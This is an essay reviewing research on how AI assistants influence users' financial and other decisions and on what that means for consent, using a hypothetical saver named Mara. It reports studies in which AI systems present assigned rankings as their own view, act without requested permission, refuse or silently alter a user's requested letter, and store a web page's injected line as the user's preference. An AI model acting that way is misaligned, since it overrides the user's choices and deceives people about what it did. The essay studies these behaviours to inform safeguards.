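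The important result for Mara is that careful people who were told to correct a text, and who said they disliked exaggeration, still left most of the exaggeration in. People scrutinise a prefilled £20,000 much less than a paragraph about their own politics.

The comparison is limited because Röttger and colleagues didn't vary what would happen if a writer did nothing, so they can't separate the effect of the default from the appeal of a well-written paragraph. An experiment on Mara's transfer form would need three groups, as Johnson and Goldstein's did: one with £20,000 already in the box, one with £12,000 and one with an empty box. The empty box would show what savers enter when the assistant suggests no amount, which gives a baseline for measuring how far each prefilled amount moves them.

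### Rankings and personal details

An option's position in a list influences people less than a default does, since they still have to choose something. In the bookshop experiment, placing sponsored books first and describing them neutrally had a real but modest effect, with 26.8% of people choosing one, compared with 20% by chance. A ranking influences people more when an assistant can explain it in terms of their own lives.

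Financial assistants have begun to collect the details they would need for this. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, note that since June 2026 ChatGPT has let people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories." In their experiment, 240 Americans with some investing experience ranked three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The companies were real and comparably attractive, so no ranking was correct.

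The researchers assigned the AI, GPT-5.4, a ranking to argue for, rotating through all six possible orders, and the AI presented it as its own judgement. For half the participants, it also had to connect every reply to a fact about them, such as their job, age, income or household. The evidence about the companies and the order of the arguments stayed the same, so only the framing and emphasis changed, much as when Mara's assistant brings up her boiler.

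With personal details, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. To measure whether people moved toward the AI's ranking, the researchers added up how many places each company would have to move to turn one ranking into the other, which gives a distance between 0 and 4. People started 2.65 from the AI's ranking on average. They moved 1.48 closer with personal details (about 56% of the gap) and 0.98 closer without them (about 37%).

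No group ranked the companies twice without talking to an AI, so some people may have changed their minds for their own reasons. But the AI's ranking was unrelated to theirs, so such changes would have moved people away from it about as often as towards it and left the average distance the same. Even the smaller movement of 0.98 is therefore good evidence that the AI's arguments persuaded people.

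People noticed the personalisation, rating how far the AI had tailored its recommendations to them at an average of 5.6 out of 7 when it had their personal details and 3.4 when it didn't. They also reported feeling more influenced when it had these details, but did not rate it as more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. A company therefore could not have detected the change in its customers' decisions by monitoring trust scores.

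Influence can therefore be a problem even when it isn't hidden. The participants could see the AI's ranking beside their own, knew that it was using facts about them and were regularly reminded that the decision was theirs. Those who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. However, they also had the most room to move. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were easier to influence, so a newcomer like Mara may be more susceptible.

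Adapting the AI's manner to a person's personality had no reliable effect on rankings, but explaining why the recommendation suited someone in their position did change them. Good human advisers also give such explanations, and clients should want them when the recommendation is honest. Here, though, the AI could explain any of six rankings equally well, including opposite ones, so a convincing personal reason was no sign that the ranking suited the person.

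### Ordinary conversations

Experiments show what an AI can do when someone tells it to steer people. To study everyday use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, over one week in December 2025. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for conversations with the potential to distort a person's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. They defined an action as distorted if it didn't fit the person's own values, and a conversation as having the potential to distort actions if the person handed Claude decisions in which those values mattered.

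Severe potential for distortion was rare. It was most common for beliefs about reality, where it appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The classifiers also checked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a person acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written. These signs appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs, 0.018% for actions, and none for value judgements. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, 0.018% would be 18,000 conversations a day.

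Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, but in under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of all use. The decisions people handed over were most often about personal relationships, followed by careers, and decisions about money were also common. The typical user asked what to do or say, accepted the answer and came back for the next step. Some later regretted it, including, in one group of cases, people who had sent messages the assistant wrote and then complained that the words weren't really theirs.

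In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations where the user had actually taken on a false belief were also rated above average, presumably because the user still believed it. Ratings were well below average only for conversations with distorted actions or value judgements, where the signs of distortion often included the user's regret.

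The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like and that developers use to help train assistants. They used it to select the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. This did not make such replies much more or less common. That result is less alarming than the users' ratings, but it suggests that ordinary training would not remove the problem.

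The low rates in ordinary conversations are compatible with the large effects in the experiments because the two measure different things. The bookshop experiment had a search group, which showed what people would have chosen without persuasion. Sharma and colleagues had only the conversations, so they couldn't know what a person would have done without the assistant, what that person valued, or what happened after the chat ended. They say their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to complain, and people who never notice the distortion can't report it.

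This method could miss cases like Mara's. Under the researchers' scheme, seeking input while keeping the final say counts as mild potential at most. Mara expresses no regret because for now she has none, and a hidden fee would not appear in the text. A company could examine a million such conversations and find almost no sign of distortion, even if it had moved a large share of its customers into five-year accounts.

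The figures can also overstate the problem. Asking an assistant what to do is often sensible, and the researchers stress that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. A person who asks for help with a difficult message and sends it unchanged may have said exactly what she meant. The data come from a single assistant, and the automatic classifiers made some mistakes.

### Assistants that nobody told to steer

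The largest effects come from assistants set up to favor a particular choice or opinion. Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to promote certain books, Williams-Ceci and colleagues chose which side their autocomplete would take, and Rahman and colleagues assigned their AI a ranking to defend. These studies show that such assistants can change many people's choices and opinions, and that people often fail to notice or resist the influence. The studies don't establish that assistants without an assigned position influence people as strongly.

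The results for the neutral chatbot in the bookshop experiment are somewhat reassuring. It described sponsored and ordinary books in nearly identical language, and people chose sponsored books only slightly more often than with search. But its instructions kept it to the original descriptions, so it had little chance to recommend books, as ordinary assistants do. An assistant can also consistently favour certain books, such as bestsellers, without anyone intending or measuring it. The experiment would not have detected this, because sponsorship was random and bestsellers were no more likely than other books to be sponsored.

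The best evidence of such a tilt comes from the political paragraphs. Nobody told the three models to exaggerate, yet all three pushed in the same direction. The effect was a shift of 4.5 points out of 100 in how readers saw the writers, much smaller than the effects of deliberate persuasion. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce it. Röttger and colleagues found that people regularly approve, as a statement of their own view, something stronger than what they wrote themselves, but didn't test whether the writers' opinions changed.

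So the 63% figure is most relevant to Mara if her assistant's developer earns a fee on five-year accounts, or if something else rewards the assistant when she agrees, as a consent override could. Without any such reward, the effect is probably smaller, but nobody can estimate its size from the bookshop results. A bank could measure it directly by giving some savers its ordinary assistant and others a plain table with the same accounts, rates and withdrawal rules, then comparing what the two groups ask for. Better explanations might account for some of the difference, so the bank would also need to check how well each group understood the accounts.

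## Approval prompts, standing permissions and stored preferences

Before an agent spends money or sends a message, it usually shows an approval prompt, a short description of the action with buttons to allow or refuse it. In many products this is the main safeguard against actions the user doesn't want. Mara would have to notice any problem with the assistant's advice when the prompt appears, but by then the assistant has already made most of the decisions.

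### What the assistant decides before Mara clicks

| Step | What Mara sees | What the assistant chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A plan to open the five-year account | The account, the amount and the alternatives it leaves out |
| Timing | A prompt, just after she has read about the extra £820 | When to ask, and how many steps one question covers |
| Description | "Move £20,000 to a fixed account at 4.5%" | Which facts go in the prompt and which she must look for |
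| Answer | "Allow once", "Always allow" or "Refuse" | Nothing, unless it recommends a button |
| Action | A message that the money has moved | Details the prompt left open, such as the date |

Product designers can make some of these choices in advance, for example by having every payment prompt show the withdrawal rules, but the assistant has to make the rest.

"Always allow" creates a standing permission, which approves a class of actions before anyone proposes them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out the permission settings of five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings at all.

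Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users mark each kind of action "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Even under "Needs approval", it once created an email draft without asking, and said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the researchers' request. A draft is harmless because it can be deleted, but an agent that infers permission from a request is deciding for itself what counts as consent, and the user's request may only repeat what the assistant proposed.

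Some permissions were also hard to take back. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, still had access to a folder when the user reopened an old session, and the researchers found no setting in the app to revoke that access. They ran these tests in May and June 2026, and the products may have changed since.

### Rules that people write for themselves

Mara could set rules before the assistant suggests anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 on 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions in a day of emails and travel. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were overreach, meaning the assistant did something nobody had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions.

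One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first and passed ten to the person, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group wrote four rules beforehand, choosing whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four areas: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action (34 people) | AI reviewed first (44 people) | Wrote own rules (35 people) |
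|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Overreaching actions approved at a prompt | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |
| Prompts per person, all actions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The people who wrote their own rules let the most overreach through. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still went to a prompt. The assistant carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group. Users had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

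After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Its 14.5-point gap with the AI-reviewed group was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

It isn't clear why they approved so much. Prompts reached only people who had chosen "ask", so the wariest, who chose "never", are missing from the 199. This can't explain the whole gap, because the 60% in the table counts every action that a "never" rule blocked as a refusal. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already been careful, but Yan didn't collect their reasons, and the three designs differed in several ways. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the rule-writing group, though the result was similar among people who joined earlier.

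Not all of the 133 approvals were mistakes. All 31 people in the rule-writing group who saw a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm their flight said yes, and many of them were probably glad of the offer. The approvals that contradicted people's earlier answers are more worrying. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants about the same kinds of actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rule-writing group answered "never" and later saw a prompt for a matching action. They approved it in 24 of those cases (43%).

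Some people may have legitimately changed their minds once they saw the details. But the prompts only described the actions and didn't recommend approving them, so even without persuasion, people gave approvals that contradicted their earlier answers. An assistant that had just argued for the action might get even more of these approvals.

"Ask me before moving my savings" is therefore less cautious than it sounds, because Mara would still decide just after hearing the assistant's recommendation. "Never lock up money I might need within a year" would be harder to write and would sometimes get in her way, but she would have set that limit before the assistant recommended anything.

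### Approving without reading

In everyday use, people also get tired of approving requests, which an experiment lasting about 11 minutes can't show. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought that checking everything defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something." These answers are self-reported, so people were probably less careful than they said.

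They don't relax equally about every request. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to change or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and Mara might also slow down for £20,000. Looking harder at the prompt would help her notice a wrong amount or an unfamiliar bank, but it wouldn't reveal an account that the assistant had never mentioned.

Fatigue matters even more if the assistant learns from the user's approvals. Yan suggests that a system could spot a pattern in repeated approvals and offer a narrow standing rule, such as always allowing messages to one person. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or a deadline, and that a system shouldn't take it as a wish to stop being asked.

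Yan's safeguard is that the user must confirm the new rule. That helps, but the confirmation is one more prompt for someone who has been clicking yes all week. If the assistant proposed all the transfers that Mara approved, and then proposed a rule based on those approvals, the transfers and the rule may both have had little to do with her own wishes. Michael and Roesner found two research proposals that don't even ask for confirmation. Both update a user's permissions from past approvals and give the user no way to prevent or reverse the change.

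### Showing what several steps add up to

A better prompt might make each approval more informed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent has copied individual invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt that the file contains the rows they ruled out.

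The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four approval screens, 20 to each. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The last column below is calculated from the researchers' counts.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Share of approvals that were legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
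| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 62.5% |
| Plus the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 67.5% |
| Plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 72.9% |
| Same facts, arranged around their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 78.0% |

The final screen showed, in plain words, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The user had to judge whether that was acceptable.

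Half the requests were legitimate, and a yes to the short description raised the probability that a request was legitimate only to 0.625. That is close to the earlier figure of 0.61 for Mara's yes to a strong recommendation. A description with too little detail can therefore make a yes about as uninformative as a strong recommendation does, even when nobody argues for approval.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, and the effect of rearranging them is uncertain. Compared with the full log, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Comprehension rose by about 5 points, but that interval also includes zero. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people made 7 wrong approvals out of 30 with each screen. Outside a study, far fewer than half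 of requests would be harmful, and people who almost never see one may stop checking for them.

The researchers wrote the consequence statements for this experiment, so the statements were correct, but a real product would need software to produce them. In a separate test, the monitoring program that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations. If it missed a violation, the user would see a screen suggesting that nothing was wrong.

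A statement of the combined consequence for Mara might read: "You mentioned that your boiler is old. After this transfer, you could not use any of the £20,000 to replace it until December 2031." Both facts were in the conversation, but she may not have connected them, especially since the assistant had a ready answer about her salary. Even this screen would not show her whose idea the account was.

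### When a suggestion comes back as a preference

After the transfer, the assistant's note that Mara "prefers long fixed terms" can influence its advice for years. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, measured the effect of short notes like this by asking five AI models 100 everyday questions and varying only what each model remembered about the user. Two other models judged whether the answers left out anything that could change the user's decision or protect them from harm.

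A single line saying that the user "prefers short, simple answers" made some models leave out something critical much more often. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 64% of its answers, up from 16%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in 12%, up from 4%. Depending on the model, between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

Twenty of the questions depended on the user's own priorities, such as which of two kinds of life insurance to buy. When no note said that the user liked short answers, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With the note, Gemini did this 38% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 33%. In those answers, the models in effect treated a preference for short answers as permission to choose for the user.

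The models also failed to track where preferences came from. In one test, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained a line posing as the user's preference. Two of the five models saved it as the user's own in every trial, while Claude Haiku 5.5 never did, so better design can prevent the mistake. In another test, users mentioned during an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers. The models recorded this in 78% to 100% of trials, often as a general trait that would apply in every later conversation.

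Cahyono did not test preferences that an assistant had suggested itself, and the notes concerned how users liked their answers rather than what they liked to buy. The experiment still supports two links in Mara's circle. Assistants can store a preference without its source, and a short note can change later advice on unrelated subjects. A note about fixed terms would plausibly affect advice about her bonus, but the size of the effect could be quite different. The omissions did not clearly lead to worse decisions. When a model played the user, its plans were about as sound in most conditions, perhaps because it could fill the gaps from its own knowledge, which Mara may not be able to do.

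One remedy that worked fairly well was to have the model list one to three things that anyone in the user's situation must know before it looked at the user's profile, and then write an answer that included them. In a test where both the notes and the user's question called for simplicity, this cut Gemini's incomplete answers from 68% to 44% and DeepSeek's from 47% to 19%. An instruction never to omit important information cut them only to 58% and 31%. An assistant that worked this way would consider whether Mara might need her bonus for a new boiler before it read that she likes long fixed terms.

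### When the past outweighs the new request

Suppose that in the spring Mara asks for an easy-access account after all. An assistant that gives too much weight to their shared history may resist. In one experiment in *When History Overrides Intent*, six models each spent ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's decision to remove a senior employee. The executive then made a different decision and asked for a letter or announcement to carry it out.

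In 73 of 270 trials, the model withheld the requested text, usually by asking the executive to explain or reconsider. Of the 197 texts the models wrote, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the text in 4 of 45 trials, and GPT-5.5 produced it in all 45. The five models tested without the earlier conversation produced the text every time.

In a second experiment, 360 people used a scripted assistant to write a letter supporting an investment, and later decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without telling them. Forty-five of them sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. On average, the 60 did not think the assistant had questioned their decision any more than did people who got the cancellation letter they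 had asked for.

The other 34 senders said they now favoured suspension, but the experiment can't show whether they decided this before or after sending the letter. Their original intentions may not have been firm, since 43% of the people who got the right letter also ended up favouring suspension. Participants could send the letter, hold it or ask for changes, but they couldn't edit it themselves. Even so, these people had just given an explicit instruction and still approved something different. Mara had no opinion about five-year accounts when she started, so she has less to check a proposal against. Both experiments used history from within one conversation, and the effect of memory carried over from last year remains untested.

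An earlier instruction should sometimes override a later request. The same paper describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. He had written that rule himself, whereas "prefers long fixed terms" began as the assistant's idea. An assistant can treat the two differently only if it knows whether each preference came from the user or from its own suggestion.

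### A record of who proposed what

The simplest way to know is to write it down when it happens. Hossain and colleagues have separate software record what an agent does, so that the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account. A similar record of Mara's conversation might look like this:

| Question | Entry for Mara's transfer |
|---|---|
| What did Mara write before any suggestion? | "I've got £20,000 in savings. It should probably be earning more. What should I do with it?" |
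| Who first proposed a five-year account? | The assistant |
| Which alternatives did it show? | One: easy access at 3.8% |
| What did it find but not show? | A one-year fixed account; splitting the money between two accounts |
| Who chose the amount? | The assistant filled in £20,000, and Mara left it unchanged |
| What reasons did the assistant give? | About £820 more over five years; people tend to spend savings they can reach |
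| What did Mara add unprompted? | "My boiler is getting old." She gave no reason of her own for locking the money away |
| Does anyone pay for this recommendation? | The bank pays the developer a fee for each account opened |
| What did she approve, and how? | One transfer of £20,000, with no withdrawals until December 2031. She wrote: "Yes, do that" |
| What may the assistant remember? | "In December 2026, accepted a five-year account that the assistant proposed. Has an old boiler." |

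Suppose Mara had instead begun by writing, "I want to lock £12,000 away for five years so I can't spend it, and keep £8,000 for a new boiler." The assistant would have found an account and asked for approval, and she might again have written "Yes, do that." A log of approvals would show two almost identical transactions. But in this case the term, the amount and the reason all came from her, and the assistant could fairly remember that she likes to put some of her savings out of reach.

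The record can list the options that the assistant found and dropped, but not those it never looked for, such as paying off Mara's credit card. It also doesn't show what she would have chosen after a more balanced conversation. A record that the assistant proposed the account isn't evidence against the account, which may suit her very well.

She is also unlikely to read ten rows before every transfer. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of practitioners wanted lasting logs of what their agents had done, but 42% admitted they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning. The approval screen could show the two entries that matter most here, "I suggested this account and this amount" and "The bank pays my developer if you open it", and let her tap to see the rest.

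The last row would apply in the spring, when the bonus arrives. The assistant would have to tell Mara that she once accepted a fixed account at its suggestion and ask what she wants to do with the money this time, rather than tell her that another fixed account matches her preferences.

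## When influence makes consent invalid

A record of who proposed what can show that the five-year account was the assistant's idea, but not whether Mara's yes still gave permission. Philosophers have studied that question mainly through cases in which a patient agrees to an operation that the surgeon recommended and will perform.

### Four conditions, and how Mara can meet three

Informed consent became standard in medicine only during the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011), it replaced a tradition of trusting the doctor's judgment. Most accounts of valid consent now include four conditions. The person must have the capacity to decide. Whoever asks for consent must disclose the important facts, and the person must understand them. Her decision must be voluntary, meaning that nobody else controls it.

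Mara clearly has capacity, since she is a sober adult who manages her own money. *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018) distinguishes disclosure, which is what the party receiving consent must say, from understanding, which is what the person giving it must grasp. For example, a surgeon can disclose every risk to a patient who understands none of them.

Suppose nobody pays a fee for the account and the assistant is thorough. It gives Mara both interest rates, warns her that she can't withdraw anything for five years, and mentions that she could split the money. She can repeat all this correctly, so she meets the first three conditions. The assistant can still fill in £20,000 for her, tell her that she would lose £820 by keeping the money accessible, and, each time she hesitates, bring up people who fritter away their savings. If something is wrong with her consent, it must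 be that she didn't give it voluntarily.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes three kinds of influence. Persuasion gives someone reasons that she is free to accept or reject, and it never undermines consent. Coercion makes her comply by credibly threatening harm so severe that she can't resist, and it always undermines consent. Manipulation changes her options, or how she sees them, by some means other than reasons or threats, and it undermines consent only when it is strong enough.

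Nobody threatened Mara, so nobody coerced her. The assistant persuaded her when it pointed out the extra interest, which she could check. The prefilled amount gave her no reason to choose £20,000, so it looks more like mild manipulation. But Faden and Beauchamp count only intentional influence, so their scheme has no obvious place for an unplanned bias that an assistant picked up in training.

They require a decision to be "substantially noncontrolled." Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, reads this as a threshold. A robber with a gun controls his victim, but one who threatens to mock her doesn't, because we would expect her to resist.

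This test works less well for influences that people don't notice, because an influence can be very easy to resist and still change what most people do. Mara could easily have changed the prefilled £20,000, but she never thought about it. Customers in the bookshop experiment could also have picked another book, yet steering produced most of the sponsored choices under persuasion.

### When another wording would have changed the answer

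Framing effects are the hardest case for the four conditions. The philosopher Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that if a patient would agree to surgery on hearing that 90% survive, but refuse on hearing that 10% die, her consent can't do its job. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a patient agrees to an act under a description that covers what matters about it, we have strong grounds for thinking that she has waived her right against it.
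2. If she would refuse the same act under another description that is just as good, we have strong grounds for thinking that she has kept that right.
3. "90% survive" and "10% die" are equally good descriptions.
4. Some patients would agree under one and refuse under the other.

Hanna concludes that these patients' consent is irrelevant to whether the surgeon may operate. He finds it hard to believe that something as trivial as the phrasing of a question could decide that. He also suspects that consent in general may have less moral power than people think, since framing is so common.

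Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, denies that being prone to such reversals invalidates consent. He notes that Hanna himself accepts that consent is insufficiently informed if the person would refuse under a more informative description. Her disposition to refuse then shows that she is missing something. If the two descriptions are equally informative, a disposition to refuse under the other one doesn't show that she is missing a fact, so there would have to be some other reason why it matters. Gelinas does allow for one such reason, which is that the mortality figure might not be an adequate description by itself if people reliably understood it less well than the survival figure and the doctor knew this.

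Chwang, in *Consent's Been Framed*, accepts that framing can invalidate consent but thinks the problem can be fixed. He compares framing with ignorance. A cyclist can validly consent to buy a bicycle without knowing the risk of serious injury, or after the seller says that 90% of riders are satisfied rather than that 10% are dissatisfied. Chwang tentatively suggests that medicine has a stricter standard because the stakes are high and doctors know far more than patients can easily find out. He argues that both reasons also apply to framing. A patient whose choice depends on wording chooses less autonomously, as an ignorant patient does, and a hospital can expect someone on the medical team to know about framing.

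The remedy for ignorance is to remove it, so Chwang's remedy for framing is to remove the effect, or debias the patient. He rejects three easier solutions:

- The doctor could estimate what the patient would have chosen if she were immune to framing. But nobody can observe that choice, and a guess about it is no substitute for her actual consent.
- The doctor could give both figures, as Faden and Beauchamp recommend. But the patient might cling to whichever she heard first.
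- The doctor could look for a neutral presentation, such as a pie chart. But a patient might pay more attention to a red slice than to a blue one, so the chart is just another frame.

Chwang wants consent that the patient would have given under any of the other wordings. He cites research in which telling people to "think like a scientist" reduced framing effects, and a study of medical decisions in which listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option eliminated the effects. He concedes that different ways of debiasing might push people towards different answers and that nobody can remove every bias. But doctors can't remove all ignorance either, and they must still explain the main risks.

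In *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, Samuel Director doubts that debiasing works and thinks consent doesn't require it. A furniture seller who truthfully reports that 90% of his couches last over five years needn't add that he chose this wording because it sells more couches. People also often consent for trivial reasons. If a diner orders the salad special but would have ordered steak had the waiter mentioned that instead, he should still bring her the salad. Director thinks Hanna's argument requires the principle that arbitrary influences invalidate any consent that depends on them. He rejects this principle as paternalistic because competent adults have the right to make inconsistent choices.

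Director also argues that framing is unavoidable, so even if it is a kind of manipulation, a doctor might as well frame the choice to favour what the patient wants. He considers an objection adapted from the philosopher Robert Noggle. A man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival job candidate out of the door. Director replies that the man should bump people harmlessly, and that doctors should likewise frame choices for the patient's good. This reply is sound, but it makes his advice depend on good faith and on knowing what the person wants. Mara's assistant may have a stake in her answer, and she had no opinion about five-year accounts when she asked.

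Chwang and Director largely agree about shops, so Mara's case depends mainly on whether her assistant is more like a shop or a doctor. She asked it what she should do with her savings, which is how people talk to an adviser. The sum is large for her, and the assistant has compared accounts she has never heard of, so both of Chwang's reasons for a stricter standard apply. Director would reply that an adviser's duty to help is separate from whether the client consented. He may be right about the duty to pick a good account. But people also rely on advisers to make choices clear to them, and whether an adviser does so seems closely connected with whether the client's consent is informed.

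The evidence on debiasing gives Director some support. Warnings didn't help in the experiments with autocomplete and AI drafts. Having Mara list the pros and cons herself seems more promising than telling her that framing effects exist, but an assistant would also need a way to check whether her choice had depended on its wording.

### Whether the two descriptions really are equivalent

Everyone in this exchange assumes that the two descriptions contain the same information. Yeo's *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* challenges that assumption with experiments by the psychologist David Mandel, which used a famous problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain option when it is described as saving 200, but gamble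 when the same option is described as letting 400 die.

Mandel asked 147 people how they read such numbers when the problem stated only how many people would be saved or only how many would die. 64% read "400 die" as at least 400, and only 30% as exactly 400. If "200 saved" means at least 200 and "400 die" means at least 400, the certain option is better in the first description than in the second. In another experiment, with 228 people, Mandel wrote "at least" or "exactly" into the problem. With "at least", 67.7% of people switched between the two descriptions in the usual way, while with "exactly", 73.3% chose consistently and the framing effect disappeared.

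Yeo concludes that a doctor who gives only one figure may be misleading patients about the risk, which is a failure of disclosure. Other researchers have failed to replicate Mandel's finding that the framing effect depends on these readings, and people may have reported whichever reading made their earlier choice look sensible. Yeo replies that a reasonable suspicion is enough when the remedy is so easy. The doctor can say "exactly 10 die" or "90 survive and 10 die."

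The same problem affects Mara's £820. A reader could easily take "You would lose £820 by keeping the money accessible" to mean that her balance would shrink, while the sentence about gaining £820 describes the same difference without suggesting this. Her balance would grow in either account, by about £4,100 in the easy-access account if the rate held and by about £4,920 in the fixed account.

An adviser can influence a decision more by leaving out a fact than by changing the order of the facts. *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR* (Inarimori and Maeda, July 2026) describes experiments in which Japanese adults imagined that their elderly mother was in a coma and decided whether doctors should try to resuscitate her if her heart or breathing stopped. When the doctor mentioned that resuscitation might prolong her life slightly, 53% decided against it. When he instead mentioned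 that it might increase her suffering, 79% did. A second experiment gave people both facts and changed only the order. The figures were 73% and 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is mildly reassuring about giving people both sides, though suffering and a longer life are different facts, whereas survival and mortality rates express the same fact in two ways. The study also shows how easily versions that are supposed to be equivalent can differ in content. In a third experiment, the researchers describe two versions of the doctor's speech as having identical content, yet only one mentions suffering and only the other mentions a longer life.

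People may also treat wording as a hint. Gerd Gigerenzer, in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, denies that rationality generally requires people to treat logically equivalent statements alike. A patient who is told how many people survive an operation, rather than how many die, might sensibly infer that the doctor favours it. This makes responding to framing look less foolish, but it also makes the patient's choice depend on the doctor's honesty. If Mara takes "lose" as a hint because she assumes her adviser wants the best for her, and the adviser is after a fee, she has reasoned well from a false assumption.

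These arguments concern the moment of decision, but Mara's preference formed during the conversation. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that consent based on a person's genuine preferences can still be defective because of how those preferences arose. He imagines someone who agrees to dangerous surgery because everything in her society has taught her that only productive lives have value. She believes this sincerely, but she never had access to other ways of thinking. He contrasts her with Holt, who has a child because of social pressure and comes to value parenthood by paying close attention to it. Pettigrew thinks Holt could validly consent to a second child, because this way of forming a preference left more room for Holt's own judgement.

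Pettigrew's cases involve unjust social pressure, which is far more serious than a chat about savings. Still, his distinction suggests asking whether the assistant gave Mara the means to form a view. If it spent ten minutes helping her imagine her next five years with and without the money, she would have more room to form her own view than if it spent that time giving her well-chosen reasons for one account.

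### Influence from whoever receives the permission

Bromwich and Millum offer a different explanation of how influence can invalidate consent. They are responding to Tom Dougherty, who argues that people permit only what they intend to permit, so any feature that would have made them refuse lies outside their consent. His view has the strange consequence that a woman's consent to storing a friend's antique skis in her basement is invalid if, unknown to both of them, the skis once belonged to Stalin and she would have refused had she known. People would also have to search for every fact that might change someone's mind, and many choices that people merely regret would become violations of their rights.

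Bromwich and Millum argue that deception makes consent invalid because of what the recipient of consent does. A recipient who lies about a fact that would change the person's decision, and has reason to think it would, takes control of a decision that belongs to someone else. In their example, Yadira asks Dashawn for $50 for child refugees but plans to keep the money. She controls him as surely as if she had threatened him, so his consent is invalid. An omission can have the same effect if it implies something false, as when a doctor lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one.

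The owner of the skis concealed nothing, so the friend's consent was valid. On this account, later regret or approval doesn't change whether consent was valid, because neither changes who controlled the decision. If the assistant's silence about a fee invalidated Mara's consent, her satisfaction a year later would not make it valid.

Neil Manson argues that deception should invalidate consent only when it hides something that matters a great deal to the person. Consent might then remain valid even if a hidden fee would have just tipped the decision. Bromwich and Millum answer that a lie that tips someone's decision controls it completely, however little it would have taken for her to decide otherwise. This seems right about lies, but it doesn't settle whether accurate framing can invalidate consent. A true and clear sentence about £820 can also tip Mara's decision without concealing any fact.

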